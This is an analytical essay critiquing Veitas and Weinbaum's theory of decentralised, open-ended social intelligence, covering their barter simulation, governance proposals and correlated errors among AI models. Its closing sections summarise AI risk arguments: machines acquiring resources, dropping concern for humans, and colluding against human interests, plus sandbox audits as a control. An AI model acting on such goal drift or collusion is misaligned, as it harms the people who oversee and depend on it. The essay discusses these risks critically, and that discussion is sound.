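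*Open Ended Intelligence* goes on to redefine intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Weinbaum and Veitas object that this definition takes the agent, the goals and the boundary between agent and environment for granted. Somebody or something must form a problem before anyone can solve it. They call this formative process open-ended intelligence and offer it as a complement to the usual definition. Their best example is biological evolution, which had no goal yet produced creatures that have goals and pursue them well.

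The objection to Legg and Hutter is fair, but the new concept of intelligence excludes almost nothing. Weinbaum and Veitas accept that rivers, galaxies, buildings and wars all show some limited intelligence, because all of them individuate. To call a society intelligent in this sense is therefore to claim little more than that it took shape without a designer.

A narrower meaning of "cognitive" would make the word more informative. In the abstract of their Vienna talk, Veitas and Weinbaum describe a society that makes sense of its surroundings and of itself to anticipate what will happen. A traffic jam organises itself without anticipating anything, whereas a country anticipates when its clinics report infections, its scientists forecast an epidemic and its factories then make vaccine. By this test, some societies would be more cognitive than others, and a society might be cognitive about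 epidemics but not about debt. The journal paper would be stronger if it compared real societies in this way.

### What digital technology changes

Veitas and Weinbaum argue that digital technology increases interaction, as in their example of a traveller with a map on a phone. They say it also increases diversity because identities are no longer tied to particular bodies, as with the mathematicians who published as Bourbaki. Nobody has established whether Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of the digital currency Bitcoin, is one person or several, but the currency works regardless.

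The third effect is empowerment. Edward Snowden, a contractor for American intelligence, leaked secret files in 2013 and disturbed relations between governments. A single person acted directly on states, several scales above the individual. Veitas and Weinbaum's 2015 abstract had listed the digitization of social systems in place of empowerment.

The Snowden case only partly supports the claim. The files he leaked described how governments were using the same networks to watch millions of people. Digital technology had empowered the agencies for years, and Snowden for only a few weeks. Whether it loosens hierarchies overall depends on which effect is larger, and the examples aren't enough to tell.

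### Could the framework prove false?

Integration and disintegration can together account for any history. One can attribute a federation's survival to stronger integration, or its breakup to stronger disintegration. To predict anything, Veitas and Weinbaum would have to say beforehand which process will be stronger under which conditions.

They do have the beginnings of a measure. In *Synthetic Cognitive Development*, Weinbaum and Veitas borrow a cluster index from the neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi. For a group X within a population P it is

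CI(X) = I(X) / MI(X, P − X).

Here I(X) is the integration of the group, the sum of its members' separate uncertainties minus the uncertainty of the whole group. MI is the mutual information between the group and everyone else, or how much can be learned about the behaviour of one from the behaviour of the other. Suppose two committee members each vote yes half the time, but always vote alike. Their votes carry one bit each separately and only one bit together, so I is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the other members' votes provide 0.1 bits of information about the pair, the index is 1 / 0.1 = 10. A value well above 1 indicates a distinct group.

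A researcher could use such an index to track whether the groups in a real organisation form and dissolve faster as communication increases. A high score would not show that a group thinks, since two traffic lights on one timer would also score highly. Weinbaum and Veitas point out that the index also does not account for differences in group size.

One of Veitas and Weinbaum's claims looks testable. In a passage that the P2P Foundation reproduces, they maintain that no stable structure can outweigh the complexity pushing society towards greater fluidity. If connections multiplied while a few states and companies grew larger and lasted longer, that would count against the claim. But Veitas and Weinbaum set no time limit, so they could always say that a large state or company that survives has yet to dissolve.

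In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas argue that neither deduction nor induction applies to individuation, because each clash between agents is unique and unrepeatable. If that were strictly true, nobody could predict how a particular society will develop, so nobody would have grounds for saying that a fluid society will cope better than a rigid one, which is the journal paper's main recommendation. That recommendation requires at least some regularities to hold from one case to the next.

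### A simulated barter network

In his 2019 thesis, Veitas turned part of the theory into software. His test case was the "offer network", Ben Goertzel's idea for an economy without money. People would announce what they have and what they want, and programs would look for swaps. Goertzel and Weinbaum both sat on the thesis committee, and the SingularityNET Foundation, part of an AI project Goertzel founded, helped fund the work. The examiners were therefore close to the ideas being tested, but Veitas published his code and data, and the main result did not favour the decentralised approach.

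Two people can barter only if each has what the other wants. Longer loops of exchange are easier to fill. Suppose one person has a bicycle and wants a guitar, a second has a guitar and wants a camera, and a third has a camera and wants a bicycle. The three can trade in a loop even though no two of them could barter on their own.

In the simulation, each agent knows some other agents and has one or more proposed exchanges, each pairing one demand with one offer. Veitas represents every item by a number between 0 and 1 and defines the similarity of two items as 1 minus the difference between their numbers, so items at 0.70 and 0.75 have a similarity of 0.95. The software links an offered item to a demanded item if they are similar enough. A series of these links forms a chain, and a chain that returns to its start is a cycle that the agents could carry out as a swap.

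The simulation connects to the philosophy because searches change the network. Each search leaves new links between similar items, which later searches can follow, much as ants follow trails left by other ants. Veitas treats this indirect coordination as a special case of progressive determination, with the network as the structure and the searches as the operations.

Veitas compared two ways of finding swaps. The central method collects all items in one place and compares each with every other. In the decentralised method, each agent examines the items of its acquaintances, then those of their acquaintances, up to a set number of steps. For each trial he built a network, hid a chain of matching items among randomly chosen agents, and added one more agent whose exchange would close the chain into a cycle. He then timed both methods on the same network. He analysed 1,554 simulations, which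 took 757 hours of computing.

### What the searches found

The central search was faster in almost all cases. The decentralised search had a slight advantage when the network had few links between items, but lost it quickly as the number of links grew. Its separate searches also ran independently, so several could find the same cycle, and there was no easy way to stop the rest once one had succeeded.

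Search depth and the shape of the network decided whether the decentralised method worked at all. Veitas tried depths of 5, 10 and 30 steps on two kinds of network:

| Search depth | Random network | Small-world network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | Too shallow to cover the whole network | Sometimes missed the cycle |
| 10 steps | Too shallow to cover the whole network | Always found the cycle |
| 30 steps | Often covered the whole network, with no guarantee | Deeper than necessary |

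A small-world network has mostly local links and a few long ones that act as shortcuts. In Veitas's version, no two agents were more than ten steps apart, which is why ten steps were enough. Deeper searches were more likely to succeed in random networks but tended to take longer.

The time for a central search grew with the number of agents, exchanges and items but hardly changed with the number of links, as one would expect from a method that compares every item with every other. One of Veitas's example networks had 75 agents and 306 items. Those items form 46,665 pairs, and doubling the items would roughly quadruple the pairs. The decentralised search slowed as the number of either items or links increased.

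These results show that agents can find a complicated swap without any of them seeing the whole network, provided that short paths connect them. In the World of Views, communities keep partly to themselves, which may lengthen the paths and hide good matches. But the small-world results suggest that a few links between close-knit groups could keep the paths short enough.

### Why it does not test a society

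Veitas argues that the comparison was bound to favour the central method because he had set a known goal, finding the hidden cycle, and measured how quickly each method reached it. He believes decentralised systems show their value when nobody knows the goal in advance. Evolution, for example, had no predetermined set of species to produce, but it looks hugely wasteful to someone who counts only the species alive today.

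This is a reasonable defence of decentralisation, but the simulation provides no evidence for it. Veitas doubts that the standard method of testing hypotheses can accommodate tasks that involve real uncertainty, but some such tests seem feasible. A researcher could change the agents' preferences halfway through a search, or remove a tenth of the network, including the central computer, and count how many swaps each method still completes. If the decentralised method recovered better, the theory would have its first experimental support.

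The simulated agents also lack most of what makes a society. Veitas introduces offer networks with the example of a flea market, where buyers discover what they want as they browse and haggle. Yet he assumes, as he acknowledges, that the agents know their preferences fully and never change them. He also represents each item with a single number. This reduces value to one dimension, as a price does, although offer networks are supposed to avoid that.

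The experiments stop once a search has found a possible swap. The agents never negotiate, cheat or break a promise, and they don't have worldviews to revise or form groups that later dissolve. Veitas also asked whether searches could become more efficient by using the traces of earlier ones, which would have tested progressive determination more directly. He designed a process for this, but the results he reports compare only the central and decentralised methods.

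## Governance without a central authority: the proposal and its record

A society without a dominant worldview still has to settle disputes, fund projects and keep essential services running. Veitas and Weinbaum propose distributed social governance, in which temporary, overlapping groups coordinate with one another and no central authority directs them. They describe this system mainly in the chapter. In the journal paper, they shift attention from institutions to the process of creating, adapting and dissolving them, but leave the details to future research.

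The system provides a platform that can sustain society, lets very different kinds of intelligence share the same physical space and computers, and gives them a medium for communicating and developing together.

In the proposal, voluntary groups called "virtual states" replace nation states. Each is made up of people and machines that share a worldview, and it needs no territory, common language or national identity. Members can join and leave easily, and most belong to several groups at once. They decide directly where their resources go. Someone who wants to send astronauts to Mars puts money, skill or time into a Mars project instead of paying taxes that a government divides up.

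Under the proposal, institutions would be easy to start and quick to close. Veitas and Weinbaum think many existing institutions have outlived their purpose because the people in them want to keep them going, citing generals who start wars to justify having an army. They expect the system to be antifragile because overlapping groups could take over the work of any group that failed. They also admit it would be hard to build, since people already struggle to cooperate across much smaller differences than those between humans and machines.

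### Who maintains the platform?

The rules of this system are meant only to coordinate interactions, without imposing values. Agents otherwise follow the norms of their own worldviews. Veitas and Weinbaum say the rules would leave out goals such as protecting the weak from the powerful, ensuring free markets and preventing environmental damage.

Yet the chapter also requires a common platform that safeguards "the conditions of abundance". Cooperation is a matter of choice only "beyond the necessary support in the global platform of sustainability", so every agent has to support the platform, whatever its worldview. Veitas and Weinbaum don't explain who decides how much support is necessary, who collects it, or what happens to an agent that refuses.

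Direct funding can give each community a reason to let others pay for shared services. Suppose 100 communities share a platform, and every unit they pay towards it produces benefits worth 5 units, spread evenly among them. If each community pays 1 unit, each receives 5. But a community that stops paying saves 1 unit and loses only 0.05, its share of the benefits that its own payment produced. If they all stop paying for this reason, the platform collapses. Direct funding therefore suits sewers and disease monitoring much less well than a Mars mission, which needs support only from its enthusiasts.

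Communities can sometimes solve this problem without a state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described villages that had maintained shared pastures and irrigation systems for centuries. They had clear rules about who belonged, monitors who watched for cheating, and penalties that rose with repeated offences. This is good evidence that governance can be distributed, but weaker evidence for groups that anyone can leave, because members who can avoid a penalty by leaving have little reason to fear it.

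The freedom to leave needs protection too. If a virtual state seized the property of members who tried to leave, somebody would have to stop it. A rule against such seizures protects the weak from the powerful, so the proposal depends on at least one of the values it is meant to exclude. Veitas and Weinbaum could accept a short list of common rules, including a right to leave and a ban on experiments that might ruin everyone. This would still be far less government than most people live under today, but somebody would need the power to enforce the rules everywhere.

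### Open source and Bitcoin

Veitas and Weinbaum believe society can move towards their system by carefully dissolving its "hubs of power", and they point to trends that have already begun. They use these trends as illustrations and report no data on how well the trends distribute power.

Their best example is open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change. It shows that people with no common employer can build and maintain essential infrastructure. Eight programmers started the Apache web server in 1995, and by April 2013 it ran about 51% of the web, or some 331 million sites. One person started nginx, another open-source server, in 2002. Both competed successfully with the products of much richer companies, and much of the web still depends on them.

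However, software has advantages that most public services lack. Copying it costs almost nothing, an abandoned project harms few people, and programmers who dislike a project's direction can take the code and start their own version, which a city's residents can't do with their water supply. Apache also became more formal over time. Since 1999 a non-profit foundation with an elected board has overseen it, which gives it the kind of lasting identity that Veitas and Weinbaum want institutions to do without.

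Open source has also had trouble maintaining software that many projects depend on. Many Apache and nginx servers relied on the same encryption library, OpenSSL, which a handful of people maintained on a small budget. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in the library that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from the memory of a vast number of servers. Many large technology companies had used OpenSSL for years but began to help pay for it only after the bug became public.

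Bitcoin has let people make payments without a bank or other central operator since 2009. Miners run computers that compete to add payments to a shared ledger, and anyone who controlled more than half of the computing power could block payments or reverse recent ones. Miners join pools to make their income steadier, and some pools have become very large. In June 2014, a few months before Veitas and Weinbaum posted their chapter, the pool GHash.IO briefly reached about half of the network's power. Some miners left, and the pool promised to stay below 40%. In 2025 two other pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, together often produced around half of all new blocks of payments.

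Pools don't own their members' machines, and miners can switch pools quickly, so these figures overstate the danger. They still show that a network can remove one kind of hub, the bank, and then develop another, the mining pool.

### Votes that people can pass on or buy

LiquidFeedback is software for making decisions in large groups. Members can vote on a proposal themselves or delegate their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on. Members can take back a delegated vote whenever they like. This is close to the fluid authority that Veitas and Weinbaum hope for.

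Kling and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, studied its use by Germany's Pirate Party. They found that a few "super-voters" had collected many delegated votes and in theory had considerable power to decide outcomes, but often voted with the majority and did not fully use that power. The hub that formed therefore did little harm, but the party's online votes were mostly advisory, and super-voters might behave differently if large sums of money depended on the result.

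A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) runs on software, with little or no human management. Veitas and Weinbaum call it a "futuristic concept" in the journal paper, but an early example, called The DAO, had already begun and ended by the time the paper appeared in the January 2017 issue. In spring 2016, investors put about $150 million of the digital currency ether into The DAO, a fund whose code let them vote on what to finance. In June, an attacker used a flaw in the code to take about a third of the money.

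The investors had agreed that the code would be final, but the developers of Ethereum, the network on which the fund ran, offered a new version of the ledger that returned the money. Most of the network adopted it. A minority objected and continued with the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. The split fits the World of Views well, since two communities with different values separated and both survived. But the rescue depended on a small group of unelected developers whom others trusted in an emergency.

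Later DAOs have not spread power widely either. Chainalysis, a company that analyses digital currencies, examined ten large DAOs in *Dissecting the DAO* (2022) and found that fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. This is unsurprising when people can buy votes. Direct funding of virtual states could have the same effect, because wealthy participants would decide where most of the resources went. Veitas and Weinbaum rely on abundance to make differences in wealth matter less.

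### The lost ship

Veitas and Weinbaum use sea voyages to explain how society should move towards a future it can't predict. With a good map, a captain can plot a course and follow it. If storms or icebergs are likely, the captain has to adjust the course on the way. But a ship that is lost without a map should send out small boats in different directions, which Veitas and Weinbaum call strategic exploration. For society, this means putting most resources into many short moves, none of which goes further than people can plan. People then work out where they are and repeat the process.

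Suppose the ship sends ten boats, each with a 20% chance of finding land. If their chances are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so at least one finds land about 89% of the time. If all ten follow the same wrong map, they do no better than one boat.

On average, only two of the ten boats find land, and Veitas and Weinbaum accept that many may never return. The method works well for the crews only if a successful boat can come back for the others.

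More than a billion people now use AI, many of them for advice and ideas. If the models they consult make the same mistakes, these people may adopt the same errors without knowing it.

### How different are AI models?

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave language models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar their answers were in meaning. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river.

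Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request are bound to resemble one another. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of the answers still included a river, but the others contained many different comparisons, and changing the wording of requests reliably produced more variety.

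Schaeffer and colleagues also note that nobody had collected human answers for comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline and on which models and questions a researcher chooses.

Mistakes are better evidence than metaphors of how independent models are, because a question has a known right answer and usually several wrong ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. If that pattern continues, models will become less independent as they improve.

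Changing supplier may therefore add little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The average correlation between leading models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports another exception. The errors of Claude and Gemini were almost uncorrelated, at 0.12, while those of eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90.

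A standard formula shows what such correlations cost. If n equally reliable estimates have errors with an average correlation of r, their average is only as good as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.591 for small models that made rough numerical estimates. Thirty answers from different models were then worth about 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7.

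Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of three older models, which makes their three forecasts about as informative as 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because all forecasters face the same surprises. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro also found no clear evidence that AI had influenced human forecasters on the website Metaculus, though the study could easily have missed a small effect.

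Averaging differs from exploring, however, because exploring needs only one success, as long as people can recognise it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates the difference. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Success can be hard to recognise in governance, though, because a society that tries 15 economic policies may not know for years which one worked.

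*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) reports that some good human ideas fall in regions that AI tends to miss. These gaps persisted across 66 models, and collaboration between people and AI didn't close them. This supports the case for many kinds of mind, but suggests that a large number of AI models won't supply that variety by themselves.

### Goertzel's reply to Bostrom

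The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far more intelligent than people might wipe them out. In his view, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine could have a foolish goal. If its goal were to make people smile, for instance, it might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Most goals would also give the machine a reason to protect itself and acquire resources.

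In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that shares the book's title, Goertzel (2015) responds with Weinbaum and Veitas's concept of open-ended intelligence, in which a mind forms its own goals as it develops. Goertzel argues that the danger Bostrom describes applies to machines that maximise a fixed reward, not to AI in general. People's goals change as they grow up and learn from others. In his view, a machine that developed in a similar way could absorb complicated human values and would be unlikely to devote vast intelligence to a stupid aim. Weinbaum told Goertzel that competence and goals shape each other and cannot seriously be separated.

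Goertzel also complains that Bostrom shows disaster to be possible and then writes as if it were likely. That is a fair criticism of some passages. But developers still train leading models partly by rewarding them, so Bostrom's concern would apply to those systems even if other kinds of AI were safer. A machine that revises its goals could also revise them in ways that are bad for people.

One of Goertzel's own arguments strengthens this worry. He expects that in a struggle between powerful machines, those willing to create very different successors would beat those that insisted on preserving their goals. The winners would be systems concerned only with making the most powerful successor. He doubts that such a struggle will take place, but if it did, a system could drop its concern for humans and still win.

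Ben Goertzel, an ally of Veitas and Weinbaum, guesses that several advanced AIs that have to coordinate would be safer than one, though he acknowledges that this is open to debate. Yet he also sees a use for central control in the most dangerous period. He has proposed an "AGI Nanny", a temporary AI guardian that would police dangerous technologies while more advanced AI developed, and he concedes that it would be a kind of police state.

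### Harm without a ruler

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains how ordinary incentives could make a society go badly for people even if no machine is hostile or seizes power. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives people some influence over both. If AI takes over more of these roles, leaders have less reason to listen to the public. Each replacement may look sensible, and no single advance need cause the result.

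Distributed governance offers little protection against this process. People could leave a virtual state that ignored them, but their departure would matter only if the state still needed them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. The assumption is questionable, since people who are losing work and status may resist while they still have votes and money. But resistance large enough to interrupt progress would require coordination, and perhaps laws that apply to everyone.

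*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classifies the ways groups of AI systems can fail. They may fail to coordinate despite shared goals, come into conflict because their goals differ, or collude when people need them to compete. Collusion is a particular problem for Goertzel's guess, because several AIs can't restrain one another if they work together against human interests. The risk factors include network effects and destabilising dynamics, both of which could get worse as more agents are added. They resemble the hyper-connectivity and reflexivity that Veitas and Weinbaum blame for society's fragility.

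Some researchers accept that AI may develop as a network and try to make the network safe. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider a "patchwork AGI", in which many limited agents with different skills together reach a general intelligence that none has alone. This is close to what the global brain theorists expected. To manage it, Tomašev and colleagues propose supervised markets in which agents trade, with audits and records of each agent's reputation.

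These markets would be sandboxes, closed or partly closed off from the human economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that the barrier could depend on the risk, so that agents for dangerous sectors might first have to prove themselves in a sealed environment. Such barriers would be built to keep failures local, which Veitas and Weinbaum hope differences in worldview will do by themselves. But somebody has to build the barriers, carry out the audits and exclude agents that cheat, so enforcement would be much less distributed than trading.

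### Who has the strongest AI?

In late 2026, a few companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have most of the strongest AI models. Everyone else uses them through services that the companies can change or withdraw. This makes the companies the kind of hubs that Veitas and Weinbaum want to dissolve.

Downloadable models partly offset this. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter them, and their makers can't take them back. The best of them are some months behind the leading models.

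A cheap model that is slightly behind the best is good enough for many everyday purposes, so access to AI is spreading faster than control over its most advanced forms. Training a leading model still takes more money and computing power than most communities could raise. Downloadable models also make dangerous experiments harder to contain, because users who can alter a model can remove its safeguards.
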